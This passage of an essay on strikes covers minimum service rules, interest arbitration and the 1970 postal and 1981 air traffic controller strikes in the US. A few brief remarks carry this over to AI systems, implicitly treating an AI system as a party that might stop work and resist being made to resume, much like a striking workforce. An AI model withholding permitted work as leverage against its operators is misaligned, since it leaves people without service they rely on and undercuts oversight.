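| Country | Flights passing over | Flights landing or taking off | Strike days, 2005–2016 | Cancellations per strike day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 50% of capacity | Some airports, usually at about 80% | 249 | 652 |
| Greece | All | Emergency, rescue and state flights | 44 | 677 |
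| Italy | All | Long-haul and island flights, and peak-hour departures | 34 | 1,043 |
| Portugal | About 33% of capacity | Island and emergency flights | 10 | 523 |
| Spain | All, with delays | Decided case by case, with island flights protected | 6 | 868 |

Italy had the most cancellations per strike day in this table, even though it protects every flight that passes over the country. Protecting overflights helps travellers between other countries but does little for people flying to Rome. It suits the Commission, whose main concern is the European network. Two controllers' unions objected that protecting all overflights would leave almost no right to strike at centres that mainly handle them. They complained to the EU's ombudsman about this and other Commission recommendations. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2042/2017/AMF* (2018) rejected the complaint, largely because the recommendations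 were not binding and the EU has no power to regulate strikes.

The Commission also recommended at least 14 days' notice of strikes. It pointed out that countries requiring that much notice had 7 strike days between them, while countries requiring less had 359. Notice helps airlines plan, but the comparison is poor evidence that it prevents strikes. France, which required five days' notice, accounted for most of the 359 days, and nine of the 15 countries without strikes required less than 14 days' notice.

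Denmark's air traffic controllers were civil servants who could not strike until 2007, when the government privatised the service and they began to gain the right. They had not used it by the time the Commission wrote, and the Commission credited this to continuous talks between staff and management. Ireland and the Maastricht centre, which handles the upper airspace over parts of four countries, had also avoided strikes in the preceding years, under local agreements to settle disputes through mediation and, if necessary, arbitration.

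Even a ban that prevented every strike would remove only a small part of the delays. In 2016, strikes caused 14% of en-route flight delay across Europe, while staff and capacity shortages caused 57%. Unions accept some limits. The ITF (2023), an international federation of transport unions, agrees that air traffic management is an essential service but argues that plans to keep it running should not prohibit strikes.

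### Minimum service as a middle course

The European rules are examples of minimum service, in which part of a service keeps running during a strike. The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association suggests this when a long strike threatens to cause an acute national crisis, and also allows it in essential services and in public services of fundamental importance. The Committee has accepted minimum services on underground railways, in the post and on ferries to islands, although none of these meets the stricter test for banning strikes. It also accepted one in a government's animal health division during an outbreak of a highly contagious disease.

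The Committee also accepts rules, in any industry, that keep enough staff at work to prevent accidents and protect machinery. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, a union lets a firm's equipment decay during negotiations. Such a rule would allow the workers to stop production but not to cause lasting damage.

The level of service matters as much as the principle. If a railway must run 90% of its trains, hardly anyone will notice the strike. The Committee therefore wants unions, employers and public authorities to set the level together and limit it to what is strictly necessary. If they cannot agree, an independent body should decide, not the labour ministry or the enterprise concerned.

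Britain's Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023 instead let ministers set minimum service levels by regulation in sectors including health, transport and border security, after consultation and with Parliament's approval. Employers could then issue "work notices" naming the staff who had to work during a strike. Workers who ignored a notice could lose their protection against dismissal, and a union that did too little to make its members comply could be sued. The Act did not refer disagreements about the levels to an independent body.

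No employer ever issued a work notice, partly because a notice could make a dispute worse. In January 2024 the train drivers' union ASLEF called five extra days of strikes at LNER, a rail operator that was considering work notices, and cancelled them when the company dropped the idea. That August the Labour government announced that it would repeal the Act, arguing that minimum service levels had not resolved any strikes and had "only inflamed tensions" (Local Government Lawyer, *Government to repeal Strikes Act 2023 including requirements on minimum service levels*). The Employment Rights Act 2025 repealed the 2023 Act on 18 December 2025.

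Nobody used the Act, so its failure does not show that minimum service cannot work. Hospitals kept emergency care going without it during strikes throughout this period. But an employer has to work with the same staff after the dispute, and may prefer a few days of disruption to compelling named people to come in. Compelling an AI system might not harm later working relations in the same way, so this obstacle could be smaller. The company supplying the system would still have a view on the level of service and on who sets it.

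### Measuring dependence before restricting anyone

Except where the state's authority is at stake, the case for a restriction depends on how people would fare without the usual provider. This is the fallback in the bargaining formula. It is easy to misjudge, and staff numbers are a poor guide to it. According to *Impact of the South Korean government's medical school expansion announcement*, residents made up 30–40% of the medical workforce at Korea's major university hospitals, compared with about 10% at major hospitals in Japan and the United States. The Jeju hospital lost a third of its doctors and still had no measurable rise in deaths, partly because it treated fewer people. The New York hospitals with replacement nurses kept their beds full, and more of their patients died.

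It also matters who does the measuring. When nurses struck for 17 days at Central Suffolk Hospital on Long Island in 1999, managers said every service was running normally. The union said health inspectors had told it about six medication errors. It also said the hospital had sent four replacement workers home for incompetence. Each side had an interest in its own account. A hospital and the company that supplies its AI system would have similar reasons to slant their accounts. The supplier might exaggerate how badly the hospital needs the system while negotiating a price, then play down that need when a regulator proposes restrictions.

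Dependence on AI should be easier to measure than dependence on nurses in one respect, because an operator can switch a system off to see how people manage, while a hospital could not decently send its nurses home as an experiment. A useful drill would have to last long enough for the people filling in to tire. Some drills should come without warning, since a planned shutdown gives staff the kind of notice that made the European strikes manageable. The operator should also check results separately for different groups of patients or customers, because harm of the kind Stoye and Warner found may not show up in an average.

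Readiness for rare disasters will remain hard to measure. If a power grid fails seriously once in ten years, a quiet week under manual control is weak evidence that its engineers could handle a bad storm without the AI system.

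## Arbitration in place of the strike

If the law reliably prevents ambulance crews from striking, their city can leave pay where it is for years and still have its ambulances. Workers who give up the strike therefore need some other way to bring a dispute to an end. The usual one is interest arbitration, meaning arbitration over the terms of a new contract. (Arbitrators also rule on whether someone has broken an existing contract, but that is closer to a judge's job.)

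### What workers get in exchange

The ILO digest that lists the essential services also contains the Committee on Freedom of Association's requirements for the procedures that replace the strike. Conciliation comes first, and arbitration follows only if conciliation fails. The proceedings must be impartial and speedy, and both sides must be able to take part at every stage. The two sides can be required to pay for the proceedings, provided the cost is reasonable and does not prevent the poorer side from using them.

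The Committee thinks arbitrators must appear impartial as well as be impartial, since even compulsory arbitration works only if both sides trust the people running it. In one case, a minister had appointed all five members of an Essential Services Arbitration Tribunal. The Committee doubted the tribunal's independence and said unions and employers should each be able to choose members to represent them.

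Awards must bind the government too, even where only the legislature can approve public spending. The Committee rejects lack of budget as a reason for not carrying out an award that the government has accepted in principle, because a government could then use it to avoid any award it disliked.

Employers also lose the right to lock workers out. A hospital or fire service gives up little by this, because it doesn't want to close anyway. Arbitration therefore has to provide most of the compensation for workers' loss of the right to strike.

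The Committee accepts a strike ban in exchange for these guarantees only in essential services and the public service. By that standard, the arbitration that Canadian ministers imposed on railway and port workers does not justify ending their strikes.

In Canada a similar principle has had constitutional force since 2015, when the Supreme Court struck down Saskatchewan's 2008 law on essential services in *Saskatchewan Federation of Labour v. Saskatchewan*. *Constitutional Protection of the Right to Strike* (2025), a HillNotes summary from Canada's Library of Parliament, attributes the ruling to two faults in the law: employers had unchecked power to name essential staff, and there was no meaningful substitute for the strike. The named staff had to keep working under the terms of their last contract and had no access to arbitration if bargaining stalled.

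The trial judge had found no other Canadian law as lacking in this respect as Saskatchewan's. Laws that forbid police officers, firefighters or hospital workers to strike always give them some access to arbitration, partly because arbitration acts as a "safety valve" when tension builds up. The Saskatchewan law also required employers to work out how many staff they needed without counting managers and others who could fill in, so it took the right to strike from people whose absence the employer could have covered.

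Five of the seven judges held that a legislature that takes away workers' ability to strike effectively must provide another way to settle disputes. The two dissenters thought elected legislatures should set this balance, especially as any extra pay comes from public funds. They also argued that bargaining would still be meaningful without the threat of a strike, because the law obliges employers to bargain in good faith. But an employer can meet that duty by listening carefully to a union's demands and then refusing them.

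### Conventional and final-offer arbitration

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator hears both sides and writes whatever award seems right. *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009) describes New York State's use of this form for police officers and firefighters, and its results. The union and the employer each appoint one member of a three-person panel and together choose a neutral chair from a list of nine names. After the hearings, the three meet in private, and the chair often mediates between the other two. Sometimes all three tacitly agree on the outcome, but one side's member still dissents for political reasons.

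One worry about arbitration is that arbitrators will split the difference, which would reward each side for exaggerating. If the employer offers a 2% rise, a union that asks for 4% would get 3%, while a union that asks for 6% would get 4%. The two sides would then arrive at the hearing further apart than they began.

In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration as a remedy. The arbitrator must choose one side's last offer unchanged. Major League Baseball uses it for players' salaries. In 2021 Australia made it the default for disputes over payment between news outlets and platforms such as Google and Facebook.

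New Jersey adopted a form of arbitration for its police officers and firefighters in 1977. Under the original timetable, described in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter and Bloom, 1983), bargaining had to begin at least 120 days before the employer's budget was due. If the two sides had not settled 60 days before that date, they could agree to use conventional arbitration. If they did not agree to that, each submitted a final offer covering all the economic issues as a single package, and the arbitrator picked one.

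Suppose the arbitrator privately thinks a 3.2% pay rise would be fair and chooses whichever offer is closer to it. The employer offers 2.0%, which is 1.2 points below that figure.

| Union asks for | Union's distance from 3.2% | Employer's distance | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.0% |
| 5.0% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.0% |

The union ends up with two points less because it asked for one point more. Any request below 4.4% would have won. The employer faces the same pressure. Against a union request of 4.0%, it could have won by offering 2.6%, which is only 0.6 points from the arbitrator's figure of 3.2%. If both sides knew that figure, they would keep moving closer to it until they met there. The economist Vincent Crawford observed that conventional arbitration would then also produce 3.2%, because neither side would accept a worse deal than it could get from the arbitrator.

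In practice nobody knows the figure in advance. Say the union's best guess is 3.2%, but with a standard deviation of half a point, so that the true figure will fall between 2.7% and 3.7% about two times in three. If the employer stays at 2.0%, the union's prospects look like this:

| Union asks for | Chance of winning | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 82% | 3.22% |
| 4.0% | 66% | 3.31% |
| 5.0% | 27% | 2.82% |

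A request of 4.0% does best of the three on average. But a union that dreads losing might well ask for 3.5%, which roughly halves its risk of defeat and lowers its average pay award by less than a tenth of a point.

### How arbitrators choose

New Jersey's police unions seem to have bargained in roughly this way. Ashenfelter and Bloom collected 324 final-offer decisions and 99 conventional awards from the law's first three years. The offers and awards are expressed as percentage increases in total pay.

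| Year | Employers' average offer | Unions' average offer | Cases unions won | Average final-offer award | Average conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 5.01 | 7.14 | 68% | 6.63 | 6.55 |
| 1979 | 6.51 | 8.29 | 65% | 7.57 | 8.59 |
| 1980 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 73% | 8.10 | 8.26 |

Unions won because they had asked for about what arbitrators thought fair, while employers had offered far less. The wins alone could suggest that arbitrators favoured unions, so Ashenfelter and Bloom compared the two kinds of case, which the same pool of arbitrators handled. From the pattern of wins and losses in 1980, they estimated that the arbitrators' average idea of a fair rise was 8.27%. The conventional awards that year, in which arbitrators could choose any number, averaged 8.26%. The estimates for 1979 matched almost as well.

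Because the unions were cautious, final-offer awards were lower than conventional ones in 1979 and 1980. In 1978 the two were about equal. The model also fitted that year badly, since employers won less often when unions asked for more, and the model predicts the opposite. Ashenfelter and Bloom attribute this to confusion in the law's first year. They may be right, but setting 1978 aside leaves only two years of usable evidence.

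Other studies disagree about how much arbitrators use their own judgment. *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* suggests that in conventional cases they mostly impose their own view of what is fair. *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* (1987) found almost the opposite: they tended to split the difference and showed virtually no other systematic regard for the facts. In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, Farber and Bazerman argue for a position in between, in which arbitrators weigh the facts against the offers and give the offers more weight when the two sides are close together. It is hard to tell from real cases which explanation is right. If both sides expect an award of about 8%, they will make offers on either side of it, and a fair award will look like a compromise.

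New Jersey made conventional arbitration the default in 1996, because many people believed final-offer arbitration favoured unions. Kong, Silveira and Tang, in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, used the change to compare the two systems. They used 586 final-offer cases from 1978 to 1995 to model how each side chooses its offer, then simulated how the conventional cases of 1996 to 2000 would have gone under final-offer arbitration.

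Stevens was right about exaggeration, since the offers were more than twice as far apart under conventional arbitration. Arbitrators also learned more about local conditions, such as the state of the town's finances, from moderate offers. Even so, conventional awards came closer to the ideal rise, which Kong and colleagues define as the one that best serves the public interest under New Jersey law. The freedom to set any figure, rather than choose between two offers, outweighed the poorer information. This result depends on the model, because nobody can observe the ideal rise directly. The reformers' suspicion about pay had a little truth in it, as final-offer arbitration would have produced slightly higher awards in these cases.

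### Does arbitration discourage bargaining?

After the Second World War, many labour experts opposed compulsory arbitration because they thought it would damage negotiation. Some expected a "chilling" effect, in which each side holds back concessions to strengthen its position before the arbitrator. Others feared a "narcotic" effect, in which parties that use arbitration once come to rely on it.

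New York's record allows a long test of both. The Taylor Law of 1967 banned strikes by public employees and offered them mediation and fact-finding, in which a neutral person investigates the dispute and recommends a settlement that neither side has to accept. In 1974 the state added compulsory arbitration for police officers and firefighters as a three-year experiment, and it has extended the arrangement ever since. Kochan and colleagues compared that experiment with the years from 1995 to 2007:

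| | Firefighters, 1974–76 | Firefighters, 1995–2007 | Police, 1974–76 | Police, 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that reached deadlock | 57% | 28% | 74% | 40% |
| Contracts settled by an arbitrator's award | 26% | 7% | 31% | 9% |

Early evidence gave the critics some support. Deadlocks became about 16% more likely when arbitration replaced fact-finding, and the two sides were about 15% more likely to go to the last stage of the procedure. They had also been relying more on outside help with each round of negotiations, though this trend began under fact-finding. Later, however, deadlocks became rarer, and arbitrators decided only about a quarter of them, compared with more than two-fifths in the 1970s.

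Nobody recorded how many contracts came up for renewal each year, so for these figures Kochan and colleagues estimated the number from the average contract length. The state had no systematic records for the years between 1976 and 1995, and a flood destroyed what it did have. Some cities also use arbitration much more than the average. Buffalo's police and firefighters have needed an arbitrator nearly every time they negotiated since 1995, and Rochester and Syracuse use arbitration often too. Cities in financial trouble seem to rely on it more, perhaps because a mayor who has to raise taxes would rather have an arbitrator take the blame.

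In New Jersey, the share of police negotiations that ended in arbitration also fell at first, from 49% in 1978 to 30% in 1980.

A falling arbitration rate is weaker evidence of healthy bargaining than it looks. Ashenfelter and Bloom point out that if both sides can predict the award, they will agree on that figure themselves to save the arbitrator's fee. Almost no cases would then reach arbitration, yet the arbitrator would in effect have decided them all. Something like this may have happened in New York. Both sides learned over the years that arbitration seldom brought either of them a major gain, and although they still negotiated, they may have been negotiating over less.

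Final-offer arbitration has not clearly produced more settlements than conventional arbitration. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, had people bargain in a laboratory under each system, with equal uncertainty about what award the arbitrator would consider fair. Participants reached deadlock at least as often under final-offer rules. The journal version, by Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992), also reports fewer disputes when disputes cost more. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, note that a series of earlier experiments had found fewer disputes under conventional arbitration, mostly in settings where both sides had the same information.

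This is a problem for Stevens's theory, which relied on fear of an all-or-nothing result to push people into agreement. In the 1990 experiment, less predictable awards did lead to fewer disputes. But under final-offer rules, a side that fears losing can protect itself by making a moderate offer, which gives it less reason to settle. Outside the laboratory, the number of arbitration awards in New Jersey hardly changed after the switch in 1996.

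### Does it prevent strikes?

No police or firefighter unit covered by New York's arbitration law stopped work completely in the 30 years that Kochan and colleagues studied. The state recorded twelve smaller incidents, most of them apparently sick-outs or refusals to work overtime. Eight happened in Yonkers between 1977 and 1981, when a state board was overseeing the city's finances. New York's teachers, who had no compulsory arbitration, went on strike 33 times between 1977 and 2007.

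Arbitration alone does not explain the rarity of police and fire strikes. Strikes were already illegal, and the last round of police and fire negotiations under fact-finding had passed without one. The state also has an unusual rule, the Triborough doctrine, which keeps an expired contract in force until a new one replaces it. A union that strikes forfeits part of this protection. *Police and fire pay keep rising benefits sticky under arbitration*, from the Empire Center, a New York think tank that campaigns for lower public spending, argues that strikes have also been exceedingly rare among the state's other public employees, most of whom cannot demand arbitration. That is true of recent decades, but the ban worked less well at first, with nearly 40 public-sector strikes in the two years after the Taylor Law passed.

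Comparisons between states give better evidence. *Collective Bargaining and Compulsory Arbitration* examined 2,998 municipal police departments. Among states that required cities to bargain with police unions, those with compulsory arbitration had significantly fewer police strikes. States that adopt arbitration may differ in other ways that reduce strikes, but the result agrees with New York's experience. The federal government also gave postal workers binding arbitration after their illegal strike in 1970.

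### The employers' complaint about cost

Cities in New York opposed arbitration on principle from the start, and many employers also blame it for high wage bills. The Empire Center's *Taylor Made* argues that arbitration has tended to drive up police and fire pay and has hindered creative efforts to improve efficiency.

Arbitrated and negotiated pay rises would be similar even if arbitration had raised both, because arbitrators copy other settlements and employers settle knowing what an arbitrator would give. The common reply that arbitrators award no more than employers agree to voluntarily therefore doesn't answer the complaint that arbitration raises pay. In New Jersey, for example, negotiated rises for police and firefighters averaged 3.70% a year between 1993 and 2007, and arbitrated rises averaged 3.63%. *The Effect of Final-Offer Arbitration on the Salaries of Municipal Police Officers*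 (Bloom, 1980) had also found no significant difference in that state.

A better test compares states that have arbitration with states that do not. In 1960, police pay was about 10% higher in the states that later passed laws on public-sector bargaining than in other states, and by 2000 the gap had grown to 22%. But pay rose by nearly the same amount in states with arbitration as in states that offered only mediation or fact-finding, which suggests that bargaining itself widened the gap. In the 1990s, police pay rose after inflation by 6.5% in New York, 5.9% in other arbitration states, 8.8% in states with mediation or fact-finding, and 5.3% in states without a bargaining law. When Kochan and colleagues adjusted for workers' education, age and other differences, they again found no sign that arbitration had made pay grow faster.

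Earlier studies mostly agree that arbitration has little effect on pay. A few found small increases, and work covering 1970 to 1990 put the average effect at about zero, with a slight rise in the Midwest. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, also reports no difference in pay between arbitration and mediation, but says fact-finding tends to favour employers, leaving pay 2–5% lower than under other procedures. A city that compares arbitration with fact-finding may therefore be right that arbitration costs more.

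The complaint about efficiency is harder to dismiss, because these studies measure wages and would miss the cost of an outdated staffing rule or an expensive health plan. Kochan and colleagues found that arbitrators are reluctant to innovate and prefer to leave major changes, such as restructuring health insurance, to the two sides. This caution protects a union from a reckless award, but it also lets either side block a reform by refusing to agree to it. Where work is changing quickly, blocked reforms could matter more than a fraction of a percentage point on pay.

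### The unions' complaint about lost power

Arbitration changes what each side can expect if talks fail, so pay no longer depends on how much damage a strike would do. Workers with the most leverage therefore have the most to lose from it. Suppose the ambulance crews and the city in the bargaining example both expect an arbitrator to divide their 100 points equally. Neither will then accept less than 50, so each gets 50. Under threat of a strike, crews whom nobody could replace would have got 80, while crews whom army medics could fully replace would have got nothing. With arbitration, the first group loses 30 points and the second gains 50.

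Public employees who can't strike seem to lose a moderate amount of pay on average. According to the Economic Policy Institute, those with the right to strike earn about 2–5% more than those without it. People whose absence would endanger lives presumably have more leverage than the average public employee, so they may lose more.

Some unions object to arbitration for reasons beyond pay. When workers strike, they act together and make their case in public, whereas in arbitration a few representatives present it to a panel. In the Saskatchewan case, the Supreme Court of Canada observed that arbitration and similar methods generally lack this collective character and may make bargaining less effective over time. It still accepted arbitration as a substitute where a full strike would be dangerous.

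The Court also quoted the labour lawyer Paul Weiler's reply that a union should be able to choose arbitration if so many staff must keep working that a strike would put no real pressure on the employer. A union in that position has little to lose by arbitration. A small-town police force that could never win a strike also has little to lose, because an arbitrator will compare its pay with that of similar forces elsewhere.

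New York's unions complain that arbitration takes too long. In 1976 an award came an average of 300 days after the old contract ended. Between 2001 and 2006 the average was 790 days for police officers and 751 for firefighters. An arbitrator there cannot set terms for more than two years unless both sides consent, so most new contracts had already expired by the time the award arrived. This falls well short of the speedy proceedings the ILO requires.

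Unions and cities both contribute to delays in arbitration. The Triborough doctrine keeps workers on their old pay and benefits while they wait for a new contract, which protects them but also makes waiting easier. Some officers like to receive their back pay as a lump sum, and a city can earn interest on the money until it pays them. A union may stall when the economy is weak, and a city may stall when it is strong, each hoping for a more favorable award later.

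Workers who lose in arbitration may also show their displeasure in other ways. *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) documents a drop in arrests by New Jersey police after they lost in arbitration, which seems to be an example.

### What arbitration takes for granted

Arbitration needs parties that have interests and can state them. A police union can ask for a 4% raise because its members want higher pay, have told it roughly what they would accept, and can say whether they would trade some of the raise for a better pension. If a party's wants are unknown, or change depending on who is asking, an arbitrator cannot tell a moderate demand from an extreme one. It is unclear whether an AI system has wants that anyone could establish as reliably as those of union members.

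Both sides must also accept the arbitrator as neutral. New Jersey does this by giving them a list of seven names drawn at random from a panel of about 60. Each side can reject up to three and rank the rest, and the state appoints the arbitrator with the best combined ranking. An arbitrator who always favoured unions would soon stop getting work, because employers would reject them. The system depends on having enough independent people who understand the job, and on having pay at comparable employers as a guide. New York's law requires panels to consider what workers with similar skills earn, which would be of little help if one party were unlike any other worker.

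Someone must be able to enforce an arbitrator's award against either side. A court can order a city to pay from its treasury, and union members who strike against an award could lose their jobs and contract rights. An award would have little effect on a party that had nothing a court could take away, or that could stop work and not be made to resume.

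## The illegal US strikes of postal workers in 1970 and air traffic controllers in 1981

Federal employees in the United States can lose their jobs and go to prison for striking. About 200,000 postal workers struck anyway in March 1970. They won a pay rise and binding arbitration, and the government dismissed none of them. In August 1981 about 12,000 air traffic controllers broke the same ban. Within three days the government had dismissed most of them, and by the end of October their union had lost its right to represent anyone.

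### The federal ban

According to the D.C. Circuit's *Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (1982), an appeal arising from the 1981 strike, anyone who strikes against the federal government commits a crime and may not hold a federal job. Congress gave federal unions their first statutory right to bargain in 1978, but the same law added a sanction by requiring a new agency, the Federal Labor Relations Authority, to revoke a striking union's recognition or discipline it in some other way.

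Postal workers and air traffic controllers got little of what the ILO says workers should receive in return for a strike ban. Before 1970, Congress set postal pay and the unions could only lobby for more. *Carriers in a Common Cause*, a history by the National Association of Letter Carriers (NALC), calls this system "collective begging". Controllers could negotiate with their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but in 1981 any pay rise they agreed on still needed Congress's approval.

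### The postal strike

According to the U.S. Army's *After Action Report, Operation Graphic Hand* (1970), which is somewhat sympathetic to the carriers' complaint, a letter carrier in New York took 21 years to reach the top of the pay scale and then still earned $1,500 a year less than a city refuse collector with three years' service. In February 1970 President Richard Nixon asked Congress to postpone a pay rise for all federal employees. A House committee then approved a bill that gave postal workers much less than they wanted.

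On 17 March the union's branch for Manhattan and the Bronx voted by 1,555 to 1,055 to strike. More than 25,000 postal clerks and drivers refused to cross the picket lines, although their own union had not yet voted. The strike spread to thirteen states. The Post Office Department counted 160,000 strikers on 22 March, and the Army later estimated that 200,000 of the country's 750,000 postal workers were on strike at the peak, a day or two after that count.

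The carriers' national president, James Rademacher, opposed the strike because he feared that the government would bankrupt the union if he led the walkout. He asked members to return to work while he negotiated, but most ignored him. Nixon said publicly that many postal workers had "legitimate grievances" but refused to negotiate until they returned. On 23 March he declared a national emergency and sent troops to New York's post offices.

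The Army called up some 26,000 reservists and National Guard members, and about 18,500 military personnel worked in the post offices. They went without helmets or weapons to avoid provoking anyone. Over roughly three days they sorted 17 million letters and delivered mail to businesses and charities, but not to homes. The country normally handled about 270 million pieces a day, according to *How a Postal Strike Became a National Emergency for Richard Nixon*, so the troops sorted about 6% of a normal day's mail.

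The letter carriers' history calls the troops ineffective, but postal supervisors told the Army that the soldiers did better than new civilian recruits would have done. Both judgments are plausible, since soldiers can learn to sort letters quickly but there were too few of them. The Army estimated that full service in New York City alone required 50,000 people. Its plan for a wider strike called for more than 115,000 troops to provide only minimal service in 35 cities.

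Nixon had hinted that he would send soldiers to other cities, which may have persuaded some strikers there to return to work. The New Yorkers stayed on strike until their branch officers told them, incorrectly, that the government had agreed to nearly all their demands. The officers were describing the union's own proposal, later known as the "phantom package". It remains unclear whether anyone meant to deceive the members.

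Real negotiations began at once, and by 2 April the two sides had agreed on a 14% rise. Postal workers would get 6% immediately, backdated to December, and the other 8% when Congress passed a law to reorganise the Post Office. The time needed to reach top pay would fall from 21 years to eight. That August, Congress passed the Postal Reorganization Act, which turned the Post Office into an independent agency. The Act gave postal unions full bargaining rights, with binding arbitration for unresolved disputes, but the strike ban stayed in place.

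This settlement also suited Nixon, who wanted an independent postal agency. The dispute over pay had blocked that plan in Congress. The agreement tied more than half of the raise to the reform, which gave the unions a strong reason to support it.

### The controllers' demands

The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) had disrupted air traffic since its founding in 1968. That summer its members slowed traffic by following old rules to the letter. In 1970 thousands called in sick and nearly halted commercial flying, as the ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* recounts. Controllers then received better pay and retirement benefits, according to *The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) Strike* (2012). But the 1970 dispute left the union under a court injunction against further strikes, which later proved very expensive.

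In 1981 PATCO asked for a 32-hour week, a $10,000 raise for every controller and better pensions. Its members then earned between $20,000 and $50,000 a year, according to *The 1981 PATCO Strike*, a 2021 retrospective from the University of Texas at Arlington Libraries. The FAA estimated that these demands would initially cost more than $700 million a year.

On 22 June the union's president, Robert Poli, accepted an offer worth about $40 million. Controllers would get 42 hours' pay for a 40-hour week, a larger premium for night work, and 14 weeks' pay for retraining if they became medically unfit after five years in the job. The offer did not shorten the working week. *PATCO Strike* explains that Poli had little choice, because a strike vote had just fallen short of the 80% support the union required. But the union's board then urged members to reject the deal, and Poli joined it. Members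 rejected the deal by 13,495 votes to 616.

### The dismissals

The strike began at 7 a.m. on 3 August 1981. Of the 9,304 controllers due to work that day, only 2,308 came in. About four hours later President Ronald Reagan, whom PATCO had endorsed in the 1980 election, told the strikers that they would lose their jobs unless they returned within 48 hours. The FAA's *A System in Turmoil*, a chapter of the agency's official history, records that about 875 returned. On 5 August Reagan dismissed the rest, 11,345 people by the usual count and about 11,400 by the FAA's. Later, 440 of them won their jobs back on appeal.

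A judge fined the controllers' union, PATCO, on a rising scale that would reach $4.75 million within a week, more than its strike fund. On 22 October the Federal Labor Relations Authority revoked PATCO's recognition. The Authority's chairman, Ronald Haughton, did not join the decision at first, and gave the union five days to end the strike and promise to obey the strike ban. PATCO replied that it would order its members back as soon as the FAA ended its "lock-out". The FAA had already dismissed the strikers and did not intend to take them back, so PATCO's condition would not be met, and Haughton joined the decision against the union.

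PATCO filed for bankruptcy in July 1982 with assets of about $5 million and debts of $40 million, including $33.4 million owed to airlines for violating the 1970 injunction. Controllers had no union until a new one won recognition in 1987. Reagan had allowed the dismissed strikers to take other federal jobs, but they could not work for the FAA until President Bill Clinton lifted the bar in August 1993. By 2006 the FAA had rehired about 850 of them.

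### How flights continued

The FAA drew up its strike plan under its previous administrator, Langhorne Bond, well before Reagan took office. The plan combined substitute staff with a large cut in air traffic, so the substitutes never had to do all the strikers' work.

About 3,000 supervisors went back to directing aircraft. In the first days, according to Time's *Turbulence in the Tower*, some 2,000 non-striking controllers worked alongside them. The armed forces had about 10,000 controllers of their own and eventually lent about 800. The FAA also hired temporary assistants for support tasks, which freed qualified people to watch the radar.

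On 5 August the FAA ordered airlines to cancel about half of their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports. It held aircraft on the ground until there was room for them, and kept them up to 30 miles apart in the air. Medical emergencies, presidential flights and military needs came first. The FAA barred small private aircraft from flying on instruments, which kept many of them on the ground in bad weather.

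| Date | Airline flights as a share of the pre-strike level |
|---|---|
| 3 August 1981 | 60–65% |
| 5 August 1981 | about 75% |
| August and September 1981 | 75–83% |
| October 1981 | 78% (planned) |

The range for the first day comes from two FAA figures. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Traffic Controllers Strike*, broadcast that evening, gave the agency's estimate that 60% of flights had taken off. The FAA's later history implies 65%. The autumn figures come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA. The FAA did not lift the last of its special restrictions until spring 1984.

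NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System* concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure to keep aircraft moving. But the substitutes were working very hard. In August, the Atlanta control centre handled 93% of its usual traffic with about 55% of its controllers. In a letter to the FAA that October, the NTSB (1981) described workloads as manageable but close to saturation at some facilities. Investigators watched one supervisor, who was also directing traffic, ask for help and wait four minutes for it. Most of the nearly 200 staff they interviewed said that fatigue was not yet a problem. Teamwork and pride had raised morale, but many expected the effect to wear off.

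### The cost of replacing the strikers

By 1985 the strain on the air traffic control system was more apparent. *Aviation Safety* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), said that the FAA had 13,200 fully qualified controllers before the strike and 3,400 after it. Four years later it had about 8,300, although air traffic had reached record levels. The Flight Safety Foundation, which had assessed the system soon after the strike, told GAO that the system was no longer as safe as it had been before August 1981. GAO recommended new limits on traffic. Most of the controllers, supervisors and managers it surveyed still rated overall safety as adequate or better, but 91% of the controllers said there were too few fully qualified controllers.

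The substitutes coped in August 1981, but it was harder to run a growing service for years while training the people who would take over.

Training went slowly because about half of the recruits failed or withdrew, while the FAA had planned for 35%. Many recruits had no aviation experience. Rehiring the dismissed strikers could have added experienced controllers, but more than 60% of the current workforce and 85% of managers at the largest facilities told GAO they opposed taking any of them back. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) found the FAA still about 700 controllers short of its target of 18,300, with larger gaps at some of the busiest facilities.

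An FAA executive told Congress in 2008 that the workforce had been back to full strength by 1992, eleven years after the strike, after nearly 28,000 people had entered the training programme. By his pass rates, the agency needed more than two recruits for each one who qualified. In *ATC*, Mark (2026), a former controller, rejects the claim of full strength as "smoke and mirrors" and argues that the FAA changed its staffing formula after the strike and has run the system with too few controllers ever since. Today's shortages also have many later causes.

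Airlines reported losses of nearly $30 million a day in August 1981, according to Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier*. At that rate, 22 days of losses equalled the annual difference in cost between the union's demands and the government's offer. Conceding might still have cost more, since the government would have paid the higher wages every year and other federal unions might have asked for as much.

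The airlines also had a reason to be patient. The FAA limited each airline to a percentage of its pre-strike flights, which kept new competitors from starting up. Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike* argued at the time that the limits gave established airlines a two-year break from low-fare competition.

### Why the two strikes ended differently

In terms of the bargaining formula, the government had a much better fallback in 1981 than in 1970, although each controller was harder to replace than a postal worker. A soldier can sort letters after a short briefing, while a new controller then needed four or five years to qualify fully. But the FAA had to replace only about 12,000 people and already employed thousands of supervisors who knew the work, whereas the Post Office would have had to replace 200,000. The FAA could also reduce the work by cancelling flights,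 while undelivered letters piled up.

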